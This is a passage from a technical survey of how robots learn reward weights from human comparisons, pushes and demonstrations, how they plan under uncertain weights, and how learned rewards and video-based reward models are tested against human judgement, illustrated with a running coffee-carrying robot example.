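Merker and colleagues also tested the reset and the explanations with 12 people, who compared simulated movements of a coffee cup. Participants answered ten questions in each task, with and without each addition. Both additions improved the learned reward (p < 0.001). Each helped about equally on its own, and using both worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose clearer (p = 0.026), but participants did not significantly prefer them. As in the earlier study, the robot had the correct diagnosis. The original demonstrations were also simulated, so the study did not test the whole process with real people.

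The researchers then compared this effort with that of the people who had given new demonstrations in their earlier study. On a scale from 0 to 100, physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations (p = 0.002). Overall workload was 17.4 and 24.2, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.205). Clicking on a screen is clearly less tiring than moving an arm, but the study doesn't show whether it takes less thought.

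In simulation, naming a single neglected feature improved the learned reward for the first few questions and then made it worse. A person who looks only at the laptop will choose C over A whether the laptop weight is 2 or 20, so each answer makes a high weight more probable without showing how much extra travel they would accept.

The robot also limits the length of its weight vector to one, so a higher laptop weight leaves less room for the others. The true weights of 1, 2 and 2 become 0.33, 0.67 and 0.67 when scaled to that length. If the laptop weight rises to 0.95 and the other two keep their proportions, those two fall to about 0.14 and 0.28. Laptop exposure then counts 6.8 times as much as path length, instead of twice as much. In the earlier scene, the robot would take the 2.6-metre detour although the person would rather it went over the laptop.

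The simulated people ignored every feature the robot did not name. Real people may not follow the instruction so strictly, which could be why explanations still helped participants after ten questions. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features themselves. Merker and colleagues suggest directing the person's attention to more features as the uncertain weight becomes clearer, but they have not tested when to do so.

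### Learning from a push

People can also correct a weight while the arm is moving. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the robot has all the relevant features and treat each push as information about their weights. The robot estimates the path the person intended by bending the rest of its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. It then looks for weights that make the bent path cheaper than the planned one without moving far from the current estimate. It maximises

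−θ·(Φ_D − Φ_R) − ‖θ − θ̂‖² / (2α),

where Φ_R and Φ_D are the feature totals of the planned and bent paths. Setting the derivative to zero gives the usual update rule from the discussion of missing features, which lowers each weight by α times the increase in its feature.

Suppose the coffee robot has weights of 1 for length, 0.5 for laptop exposure and 2 for exposure to the person, so it takes path A. The person's push turns A into C, which adds 0.8 metres and removes 0.7 units of laptop exposure. With α = 0.5, the weights become 0.6, 0.85 and 2, and the robot switches to C at once. The push did not change exposure to the person, but because the length weight fell, the person weight is now 3.3 times the length weight instead of twice it. A correction meant for one feature can therefore change the balance between others.

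Ten people with technical backgrounds corrected a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They used less force, spent less time pushing and got a better path when the robot learned from their pushes than when it returned to its original plan (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding at 5.1 and the other robot's at 1.7, but they did not find the learning robot more predictable.

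The robot had to adjust only its speed and one other feature, and participants had seen the path it should take. A home robot would have more features, so it would be harder to tell which one a push was meant to correct. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections (2021)* points out that people often need several connected pushes to show what they want, and that learning from each one separately loses information.

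### Combining the three

If the robot knows the features, Bayes' rule can combine all three kinds of input, because each answer, push or demonstration updates the probability of every set of weights. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) instead trains neural networks that do not need a list of features. It turns every input into comparisons. The networks learn to score a demonstration above slightly altered copies of itself, a corrected section of a path above both the original section and altered copies of the correction, and the path a person chooses above the one they reject.

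In simulated laptop and table tasks, two inputs of each kind led to lower regret than six inputs of only one or two kinds (p < 0.05). The researchers then tested the combined method with 15 people, five for each of three tasks. After six inputs, it had lower regret than two of the three alternatives in every task, and lower regret than all three in the task where the robot had to keep away from the person. The alternatives also used different learning algorithms, so this study does not show how much of the improvement came from combining inputs.

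Specifying the features in advance still helps when the list is complete. Mehta and Losey used 500 simulated people to compare their networks with DemPref, a method that estimates feature weights from demonstrations and then refines them with comparisons. DemPref did better than the networks when it had all three relevant features. When one was missing, the networks did better, and DemPref got worse as people answered more questions because it fitted their choices using only the other two features.

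In another simulation, the networks also had lower regret than Bobu and colleagues' feature-teaching method in most tasks with missing features. Bobu and colleagues had instead found that taught features beat learning from raw state, but they compared their method with a different network and gave that network different inputs.

### Which input to ask for

A robot should usually start with demonstrations. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), who developed DemPref, prove in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that collecting demonstrations before asking comparison questions yields the most information. A robot can choose better questions once it has seen what the person does. A choice between two paths also provides at most one bit of information, so learning every weight from comparisons alone could take many questions. The benefit of this order depends on how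 the robot uses the demonstrations, since it may first have to discard what they suggest about a neglected feature.

Comparisons are better when one or two weights remain in doubt. They take little physical effort, and people can judge movements they cannot perform. The person who could not reach far enough to guide the arm along path C could still choose it on a screen. Mehta and Losey suggest using differences between what people demonstrate and what they choose to discover which kinds of input are biased. Showing movements in simulation is also safer than using a real arm. Merker and colleagues note that a real arm would need a safety filter, which would hide the bad paths the robot should learn to avoid.

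A push is most useful when the arm is already doing something the person dislikes, because it improves the current movement as well as the weights. A push works less well for settling a fine balance between features, because it can change several at once.

For the coffee robot, a sensible order is to collect a few demonstrations in different scenes, check which features vary suspiciously, and then ask the person to choose between paths such as A and C. The robot can name the laptop in the first few questions and later ask the person to weigh everything together, but it should respond to pushes throughout. If its features cannot explain a push, it needs a new feature rather than another question about the laptop.

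## Planning while the weights remain uncertain

Questions and new demonstrations take time, so the robot may have to choose one path and carry the cup before anyone has answered. Suppose it knows that the length weight is 1 and the laptop weight is 2, but the person weight could be either 0 (probability 0.7) or 2 (probability 0.3). The Bayesian methods described earlier produce probabilities like these.

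### Most likely, average and worst case

| Path | Cost if the person weight is 0 | Cost if it is 2 | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.66 | 2.8 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.92 | 2.9 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.06 | 2.2 |

A robot that plans with the most likely weights sets the person weight to 0 and takes B. A robot that minimises average cost also takes B. A worst-case planner takes C, which has the lowest worst-case cost. C's cost is 0.5 higher than B's if the person weight is 0, and 0.7 lower if it is 2. On average, C's cost is 0.14 higher.

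Because cost is a weighted sum, a path's average cost equals its cost under the average weights, and the average person weight here is 0.6. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that averaging therefore ignores the uncertainty. The robot takes the same path whether it is sure that the weight is 0.6 or thinks it is either 0 or 2, with an average of 0.6. Averaging does account for the size of the cost differences between paths, though. A robot that averages switches to C once the probability of a weight of 2 passes 0.42, whereas one that uses the most likely weights takes B until that probability reaches one half. The worst-case planner takes C even if the probability is one in a million.

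Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the two approaches. Written with costs, their robot minimises

λ × average cost + (1 − λ) × average cost in the worst cases,

where the worst cases might be the worst 5%. This second average is the conditional value at risk. In the worst 5% of cases, B costs 2.9 and C costs 2.2, so the coffee robot takes B only if λ is above 0.83.

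One test of the idea used a simulated factory whose ageing machines usually cost little to leave alone but occasionally cost a great deal. Plans based on the average cost never replaced any parts. Plans based only on the worst 1% of cases always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Plans that balanced the two greatly reduced the worst losses for a small increase in average cost. The right balance depends on the stakes. A car should slow down or change lanes when it meets an unfamiliar object, but a vacuum cleaner can be less cautious about an unfamiliar floor pattern. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous movements whose effects the robot does not know in advance.

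### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Suppose the robot measures every cost relative to path B. Path C then costs 0.5 more if the person weight is 0 and 0.7 less if it is 2, so its worst result is +0.5. Path A's worst result is +1.1, and path B always scores 0, so the worst-case planner now takes B. If the robot measures costs relative to C instead, B's worst result is +0.7 and the planner takes C. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the planner always picks the reference option unless another option beats it under every candidate reward. Changing the reference does not affect which path has the lowest average cost, because it shifts every path's average by the same amount.

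The choice of reference therefore needs to be justified. If the robot compares every plan with staying where it is, it will tend to stay there when it is very unsure. Brown and colleagues also tried using a demonstration as the reference, in a grid of white and red cells where the demonstrator had used only white ones. With no reference, the most cautious robot took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might also have carried a high penalty and a short route limited the total. When they measured its performance relative to the demonstration, the most cautious robot avoided red cells.

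Paths can also be compared by regret, which is how much worse a path does than the best path under a given candidate weight. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose the behaviour with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards that fit the feedback, without giving those rewards probabilities. With regret as the loss, B's worst case is 0.7 and C's is 0.5, so the robot takes C. If the robot can choose at random, taking B with probability 5/12 and C otherwise gives an average regret of 0.29 whichever weight is correct. Lazzati and Metelli note that even the smallest worst-case loss may be too large to accept, in which case the robot needs more feedback.

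### Treating a designer's reward as evidence

The uncertain weights may come from a designer rather than from demonstrations. Suppose a designer gives the coffee robot weights of 1, 2 and 0, tests it at a table where nobody is sitting, and is happy to see it take path B. The robot can learn nothing from the zero about the right person weight, because any person weight would have produced the same behaviour there.

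Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build their method, Inverse Reward Design, on this idea. They treat the designer's reward as evidence only about which behaviour is good in the training environment. Let θ̃ be the designer's weights and Φ̃ the average feature totals of the paths that those weights produce in training. If the true weights are θ, the probability that the designer writes θ̃ is

P(θ̃ | θ) = exp(−β θ·Φ̃) / Z(θ).

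Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards, and Z(θ) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior, as in Bayes' rule, gives the relative probability of each candidate θ.

At the empty table, every path has zero person exposure, so the person weight has no effect on the formula and its probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3. The laptop weight becomes clearer. Suppose β is 5 and the designer could choose only between weights that lead to A and weights that lead to B. They would choose weights that lead to B with probability 0.18 if the true laptop weight were 0, and with probability 0.996 if it were 2. The designer's choice of weights that lead to B therefore multiplies the odds of a laptop weight of 2 over a weight of 0 by about 5.5.

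Calculating Z(θ) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible reward. The researchers try two approximations. One plans for a random sample of rewards and adds up the results. The other replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over paths:

Z(θ) ≈ (Σ exp(−θ·Φ(ξ)))^β.

This turns the calculation into maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The robot acts as if it had seen β demonstrations with the feature totals Φ̃.

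### Lavaland

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The training map had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. They compared a robot that optimized the designer's reward as written with one that inferred a range of possible rewards and planned for the worst case among them.

In the first test, both robots had a feature for lava, but the designer had no reason to set its weight correctly. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava, while the literal one could drive through it. In the second test, each robot had two sensors that had always agreed in training. Lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The literal robot could mistake lava for the target, while the cautious one headed for a cell that both sensors identified as the target.

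The third test had no lava feature. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a different distribution for each type of terrain. The designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to 1,000 examples of these three terrain types. The cautious robot again avoided lava, with results close to those of the first two tests. Lava produced unfamiliar numbers, so rewards that matched on the training map differed on lava cells. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot could then drive into lava that the classifier had labelled as the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because the designer's reward was no longer a weighted sum of the 50 numbers.

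These results also depended on how the robot planned. It did much better when it took the worst case separately at each step than when it took it once for the whole path. The researchers think this is because the robot had only a sample of rewards, and for a whole path, a single sampled reward would have to penalise every dangerous terrain at once. Of the three reference points, the average feature totals from training worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training map.

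### Asking the designer again

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, ask the designer to choose from a series of small sets of rewards. For example, if one reward leads to outcome A and the other to B, the answer shows which the designer dislikes less, even though they really want C. In simulations, as few as five questions using randomly picked small sets led to lower regret in new environments than the original method, and picking informative sets helped further. The robot still could not learn the weight of a feature absent from the training environment.

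In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the robot collects the environments it meets in use and asks about them in batches. It plans cautiously until it has learned the weights. In a simulated grid where new features appeared with each batch, the robot reached the best possible performance after about 40 answers. A program gave those answers, but a real person would have to judge each question separately in every environment of the batch.

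### Limits on the loss from a chosen path

Before the robot moves, an engineer may want to know how bad its path could be. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate this from a sample of plausible rewards:

1. Draw many sets of weights, in proportion to their probability given the demonstrations.
2. For each set, find the best behaviour and calculate the regret of the robot's planned behaviour.
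3. Sort the regrets and read off a high percentile, moving slightly further up the list to allow for the limited sample.

With 1,000 samples, a 95% confidence limit on the 95th percentile of regret is the 961st smallest value. For the coffee robot, about 700 samples have a person weight of 0 and 300 have a weight of 2, so the limit is 0.7 for B and 0.5 for C.

This comparison depends on how we scale the weights. Brown and Niekum make the weights' absolute values add up to one, because otherwise regret could be arbitrarily large. If we do the same, dividing weights of 1, 2 and 0 by 3 and weights of 1, 2 and 2 by 5, the limits become 0.14 for B and 0.17 for C, so B now looks safer. If we instead keep the length weight at 1, we assume that an extra metre of travel matters equally in both cases. We cannot learn from demonstrations whether it does, for the same reason that we cannot use them to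 distinguish careful people with mild preferences from careless people with strong ones.

In 200 random grid worlds, the 95th-percentile limit after one demonstration averaged 0.94 and was at least as high as the true regret in 98% of the tests. An earlier theoretical guarantee would have required 23,146 demonstrations to give the same limit.

The researchers also used one demonstration of safe driving in a simulator to rank three ways of driving. They compared their limit with a simpler one, which was the largest difference between the driver's and the demonstrator's totals on any single feature.

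| Driving style | Collisions | Limit from sampled rewards | Limit from feature totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The simpler limit ranks the safe driver last because it spent more time in the right lane than the demonstrator. Collisions are brief, so they barely affect the totals.

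The sampled limits can fall below the true regret if the robot trusts the demonstrator too much. When a simulated demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, the limits were accurate for an assumed β between 1 and 10, but often too low for a β of 50. This matters because other systems rely on such limits. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses them to choose which demonstrations to request, and *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses them to judge whether a robot has seen enough.

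### Concerns that no candidate represents

Suppose the coffee robot does not measure person exposure. The length weight is known to be 1, and the candidate laptop weights range from 1 to 3. Path B is best under all of these weights, so the most likely, average and worst-case planners all take it. The largest regret in any sample is zero, and so is the limit, but the actual regret for the person with weights of 1, 2 and 2 is 0.7. A more cautious planner would not reduce this regret, because all the candidate weights give the same best path.

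Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot recorded each terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of those amounts would give the right reward. Their test without a lava feature does not remove this limit, because the 50 numbers already contained enough information to distinguish lava from other terrain, and some candidate rewards penalised it. A robot therefore needs a separate check that its candidates can explain what people do, such as watching for the low β described earlier.

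### When caution goes too far

One way to handle uncertain weights is to make the robot cautious about anything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would then avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava. Brown and colleagues give the example of an overly cautious car that never merges onto a busy highway.

Some measures of caution can favour a path that is worse under every candidate. Liampas tested a planner that adds a multiple of the variance to the average cost. With a multiple of 1, the coffee robot takes C. With a multiple of 100, C scores 2.90, so the robot would choose a path certain to cost 2.8 instead, although C never costs more than 2.2. In Liampas's simulations, strongly cautious robots stayed near their starting point instead of going to the goal. Of the settings he tried, a multiple of 1 gave the best balance.

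*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance robots lose by planning cautiously. The tests used 100 random grid worlds, with five short demonstrations in each. The cautious robots planned for the worst tenth of the rewards that were plausible given the demonstrations. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 is the best possible.

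| How the robot estimated the rewards | True score, planning for the average | True score, planning cautiously |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, accurate sampling | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| The researchers' faster approximation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| An older, overconfident approximation | −22.2 | 36.7 |

Cautious planning did not reduce overall performance when the robot used accurate sampling. With the faster approximation, it reduced overall performance a little and only slightly improved the average score in the worst tenth of cases, from 49.0 to 49.7. Caution helped most when the robot's beliefs about the weights were poor, but the robot still did far worse than it did with better beliefs and no caution.

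A robot can also ask the person a question instead of choosing between boldness and caution. If the coffee robot could learn the person weight before moving, its average cost would fall from 1.92 to 1.71, so asking is worthwhile if the person's time and effort are valued at less than 0.21. Merker and colleagues ran paths learned by asking questions on a real arm carrying a knife, with a box in place of the cat. After ten questions, the paths from their method kept away from both the cat and the stove, whichever feature the demonstrations had neglected.

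### Caution on moving vehicles

A fast-moving vehicle cannot stop to ask about every obstacle. Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) tested cautious planning on a full-size off-road vehicle in *TravSUITE*. They recorded about four hours of expert driving and trained a neural network on roughly half of it, using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. For each patch of ground, the network predicts a range of possible costs instead of a single number. The cautious planner uses the average of the highest costs in that range, so uncertainty about a patch raises the cost it assigns to that patch.

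On a snowy course of about 1.4 kilometres, the vehicle met traffic cones, which its training data did not include. Without caution it planned a path through them, while with caution it went around them over the grass. Over the whole course, caution reduced collisions from two to none and safety driver interventions from two to one, while average speed fell from 4.79 to 4.49 metres per second. These counts are too small to show how much safer the cautious planner is.

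To keep the vehicle from getting stuck, the software gradually becomes less cautious when the vehicle is moving slowly and more cautious when it is moving fast. However, speed is a crude signal, because the vehicle may be moving slowly for a good reason, such as a real hazard ahead.

*Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes a four-legged robot whose map stores the difficulty of the ground separately from the robot's uncertainty about it. Engineers can then change the penalty for uncertainty without retraining the network. Unfamiliar ground may be safe to walk on, and a single combined score would not show whether a patch scored badly because it was difficult or because it was unfamiliar.

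## Testing the learned reward against human judgement

When a robot plans cautiously, engineers still need to check the learned reward itself, preferably before deploying the robot. They can measure its quality in several ways, and these measures can give conflicting results for the same weights.

Suppose the coffee robot has the right weights for length and laptop exposure, but estimates the person weight as 0.8, 0.9 or 20 instead of 2.

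| Estimated person weight | Angle from the true weights | Path taken | Regret | Pairs of paths ranked correctly | Regret with C blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22° | B | 0.7 | 1 of 3 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 20° | C | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 42° | C | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

The estimate of 20 is the worst when judged by the angle between the weights, but it is the only one that ranks all three paths correctly. The estimates of 0.8 and 0.9 have almost the same angle, but only the robot with 0.8 carries the cup past the person.

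Another common test is to hold back some demonstrations and see whether the learned reward predicts them. If the person always takes C, the estimates of 0.9 and 20 both predict every held-back demonstration, and recording more demonstrations at the same table would not show which is right. In the experiments with reaching, feeding and scratching robots, Tien and colleagues found that some rewards that predicted over 99% of new comparisons still produced poor behaviour. Sometimes a reward that predicted more comparisons made the robot behave worse than one that predicted fewer.

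Regret measures harm directly, but only in the scenes an engineer tests. It also doesn't separate errors in the reward from errors in the planner. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a robot may behave badly under a correct reward because its training or planning failed.

Calculating regret requires the true weights. An engineer who does not have them can instead compare the feature totals of the robot's path with those of the path the person wanted. This comparison treats one unit of each feature as equally important. A path 0.6 metres longer than C and a path with 0.6 more person exposure than C differ from C by the same amount in feature totals, but their regrets are 0.6 and 1.2 respectively.

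### Blocking the best path

With a person weight of 0.9, the robot's estimated costs are 2.69 for A, 2.13 for B and 2.09 for C. It takes C, as the person wants. If someone blocks C, it takes B, although A has a lower true cost (2.8, compared with 2.9 for B).

The robot has this fault for any estimate between 0.833, where it switches between B and C, and 1.833, where it ranks A and B equally. Even an estimate of 1.8, which is 10% too low, gives the right path in the original scene and the wrong one when C is blocked. Gleave and colleagues describe the general problem that a robot with the right first choice but the wrong second choice looks reliable until its first choice becomes unavailable.

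Asking a person to rank paths is a cheap way to look for such faults. Each pair of paths stands for a scene in which only those two are open, so ranking A, B and C covers three scenes without anyone moving the furniture. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as

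(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ those tied only for the person. The score runs from −1 to 1. It is 1/3 for the estimate of 0.9 and −1/3 for 0.8.

The score counts every pair equally, although confusing B with C produces a regret of 0.7 and confusing A with B produces only 0.1. It also covers only the paths on the list. Suppose someone moves a chair and opens a fourth path, 3.7 metres long, with a laptop exposure of 0.1 and no exposure to the person. A robot with a person weight of 20 estimates the new path's cost as 3.9, against 4.0 for C, so it takes the new path. The regret is 1.7, even though this robot ranked the first three paths correctly.

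An engineer should test a reward in scenes that differ from the demonstrations in ways that could reveal a wrong weight. Blocking the robot's preferred path tests its second choice. Moving the laptop away from the person tests whether the robot has confused the two. Opening longer or riskier routes tests how much extra distance or risk the robot will accept to avoid a small exposure.

### Comparing two rewards directly

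Gleave and colleagues developed a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that compares a learned reward with the true one without planning any paths. It works on the reward for each movement from one state to the next. The software first removes additions of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which do not affect the best behaviour. It then samples many movements, calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, and reports

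distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards rise and fall in exact proportion, and 1 if they are exact opposites. The researchers also used a simpler version for comparison, which correlates the total rewards of whole trajectories. For the three coffee paths, estimates of 0.8, 0.9 and 20 give distances of 0.57, 0.53 and 0.42, so this version, like the angle, barely distinguishes 0.8 from 0.9.

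The researchers prove that the EPIC distance puts an upper limit on regret, even in environments where actions have different effects. The limit is useful only if the movements sampled to compute the distance include the kinds the robot will later make. To show what can go wrong, they built a reward called Mirage for a simulated point that had to go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matched the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. The distance between the two rewards was 0.00005 when the movements were sampled from an expert and 0.397 when they were a mixture of expert and random movements. Robots trained on Mirage received an average true reward of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for robots trained on the true reward.

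The same experiments showed that good behaviour is weak evidence of a good reward. One method learned a reward and a policy together, and the policy scored −5.4, close to the best result. A new policy trained from scratch on the same learned reward scored −27.3.

According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), EPIC evaluates learned rewards on movements unlike any in their training data, where the rewards are inaccurate. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove that a small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small regret, measured as a share of the range of possible rewards. A small distance does guarantee this under their own family of measures, which includes the one Skalse and Abate used to study wrong models of people. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one of these measures had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared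 with 0.778 for EPIC.

The distance between two rewards is harder to calculate for a robot that moves continuously. For a simulated two-joint arm, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate it from samples. A reward equivalent to the true one should have had a distance of 0 from it, but the estimate was 0.90. For the exact opposite of the true reward, the estimate was 1.71. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but an engineer could not have used them to decide whether a single reward was good enough.

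All these distances compare the learned reward with a true reward, which is seldom available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and placing more trust in a group that agrees. However, this would not reveal a feature missing from all of them. Several robots that lacked the person feature could agree closely and all take path B.

### Checks that need no true weights

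Some preferences are so obvious that an engineer can test a reward against them without knowing the exact weights. Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight such checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) and applied them to rewards from 19 research papers on driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail, often by writing to the researchers.

| What to look for | What they found |
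|---|---|
| Rewards for behaviour that usually helps, such as staying in the lane, rather than for outcomes | At least 13 of 19 papers |
| A clearly worse trajectory with a higher score | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash halfway through a trip above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | None of 9 rewards required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases, but one racing car stayed in the middle of the track when a better line existed |
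| A missing outcome, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| An outcome counted twice, such as crash damage that also appears under repair costs | No count |
| Weights adjusted until the car behaves well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| An incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

Failing any of the first four checks shows that the reward is wrong. The other four are warnings.

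To measure tolerance of risk, the researchers looked for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked score the same:

score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash).

Suppose a reward gives 0 for staying parked, 10 for a successful trip and −90 for a crash. Driving and staying parked score equally on average when 90% of trips succeed, so the reward favours driving even if almost one trip in ten ends in a crash. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, the break-even rate is one crash every 95 kilometres. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would have favoured driving over staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety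 standards do not apply.

A realistic crash penalty might teach an unskilled car never to move. Knox and colleagues say the car could start from a better policy, or engineers could begin with a small penalty and raise it to the right level as the driving improves. They are also wary of adjusting weights until the behaviour looks right, because the result may suit only the scenes and the learning program used for tuning. In the blocked-path example, an engineer who stopped adjusting at 0.9 would have seen nothing wrong.

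Some of these checks take a lot of work. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, and describes it as impractical to search by hand for every unwanted behaviour a reward might encourage in complex traffic.

### Reward models that watch video

Many newer robots learn from a general reward model instead of a short list of weights. The model is a large neural network that takes a video and an instruction, such as "pour the nuts onto the plate", and scores each moment or the whole attempt. It can score tasks whose features nobody has listed. But it usually estimates how well the robot is completing the task, not how a particular person weighs path length against closeness to a laptop. An engineer also cannot read off a weight and correct it, so the main way to find faults is to compare the model's scores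 with human judgements of many videos.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three such models against human judgement. ReWiND learns from successful robot demonstrations and artificially altered copies of them. GVL uses a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to score the video frames. Robo-Dopamine is a vision-language model further trained on estimates of progress. The videos came from RoboArena, a benchmark in which evaluators at several sites run robots on real tasks and score each attempt from 0 to 100. The researchers measured how often each model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the evaluator, so guessing would give 0.5.

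Agreement was 0.72 to 0.77 for picking up and placing objects, in the low or mid 0.60s for turning objects and pouring, and 0.52 to 0.62 for using tools. Some of the disagreement may reflect evaluators' individual tastes, but the models also gave high scores to some clear failures. In a separate video, a robot was told to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores.

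Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of failures in the training data. In a successful demonstration, the robot gets closer to its goal as time passes, so developers often label frame t of a T-frame video with progress t/T. A model can fit these labels by learning what the later part of an attempt looks like, without learning what counts as a mistake. The coffee robot had the same problem when the laptop was always in front of the person. Altered copies of successes help only partly, since a demonstration played backwards does not show nuts spilling off a plate. The explanation fits GVL less well, because GVL uses GPT-5 without training on such labels. The researchers think GPT-5's general standards do not match what people expect of robots.

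The researchers then gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects. For pouring and tool use, accuracy rose by about 10% only when the examples also included a score for each moment. GVL had produced these scores, and the researchers kept the ones that agreed with the evaluators' preferences. The example failures came from the same tasks as the test, so the benefit might be smaller on an unfamiliar task.

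One objection is that cameras cannot record forces or touch, but Tian and colleagues answer that people could judge the attempts without those signals. They also consider having the model estimate its uncertainty, but argue that if its data contain only successes, it is extremely hard to calibrate how often it classifies a failure as a success.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained *Robometer* on more than a million trajectories, including many failed ones. Progress in a failed attempt is hard to measure, so they trained the model to recognise which of two attempts was better. This made it 32% better than earlier models at telling successful attempts from worse ones. Robometer is also the model whose scores led a robot arm to open the wrong drawer more often, so training on failures does not make a reward safe to optimise.

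### Progress, setbacks and recovery

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests more closely what these models respond to. Its 2,792 recorded test trajectories cover 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 in the real world. Some robots made a mistake and carried on, some corrected it, and others tried to correct it and failed. The researchers marked when each mistake and recovery happened, then checked whether the models' scores fell at the mistakes and rose at the recoveries.

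| Model | Successes ranked above failures | Correlation with progress, video played forwards | Correlation with progress, played forwards then backwards | Mistakes and recoveries scored correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 33% |
| Flora | 90% | 0.94 | 0.83 | 27% |
| Robometer | 81% | 0.86 | 0.89 | 25% |
| TOPReward (larger version) | 60% | 0.94 | 0.25 | 16% |

TOPReward did almost as well as GPT-6.1 Sol on ordinary videos, but its scores tended to keep rising while the video ran backwards. Playing the videos only forwards would not have revealed this fault. The last column is low for every model, partly because a model gets credit for a trajectory only if its scores move in the right direction at every stage. If each direction were a coin toss, about 17% of the trajectories would pass. Several models' scores rose when a robot began to correct a mistake but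 did not fall when the correction failed.

The researchers also kept the video the same and changed one detail of the instruction, such as the object or where to put it. Flora gave the correct instruction a larger gain than all four altered ones in 70% of successful attempts, compared with 29% for Robometer and 20% for guessing. As in the blocked-path test, a model can recognise a successful attempt without having learned which details made it successful.

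RoboValue checks scores against what happened in the task, whereas Tian and colleagues compared them with people's overall judgements, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Both found that models were better at judging obvious outcomes than the quality of the movement. But models can still get an obvious outcome wrong. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that failed to grasp a drawer handle and left the drawer closed, yet Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave the attempt 5 out of 5.

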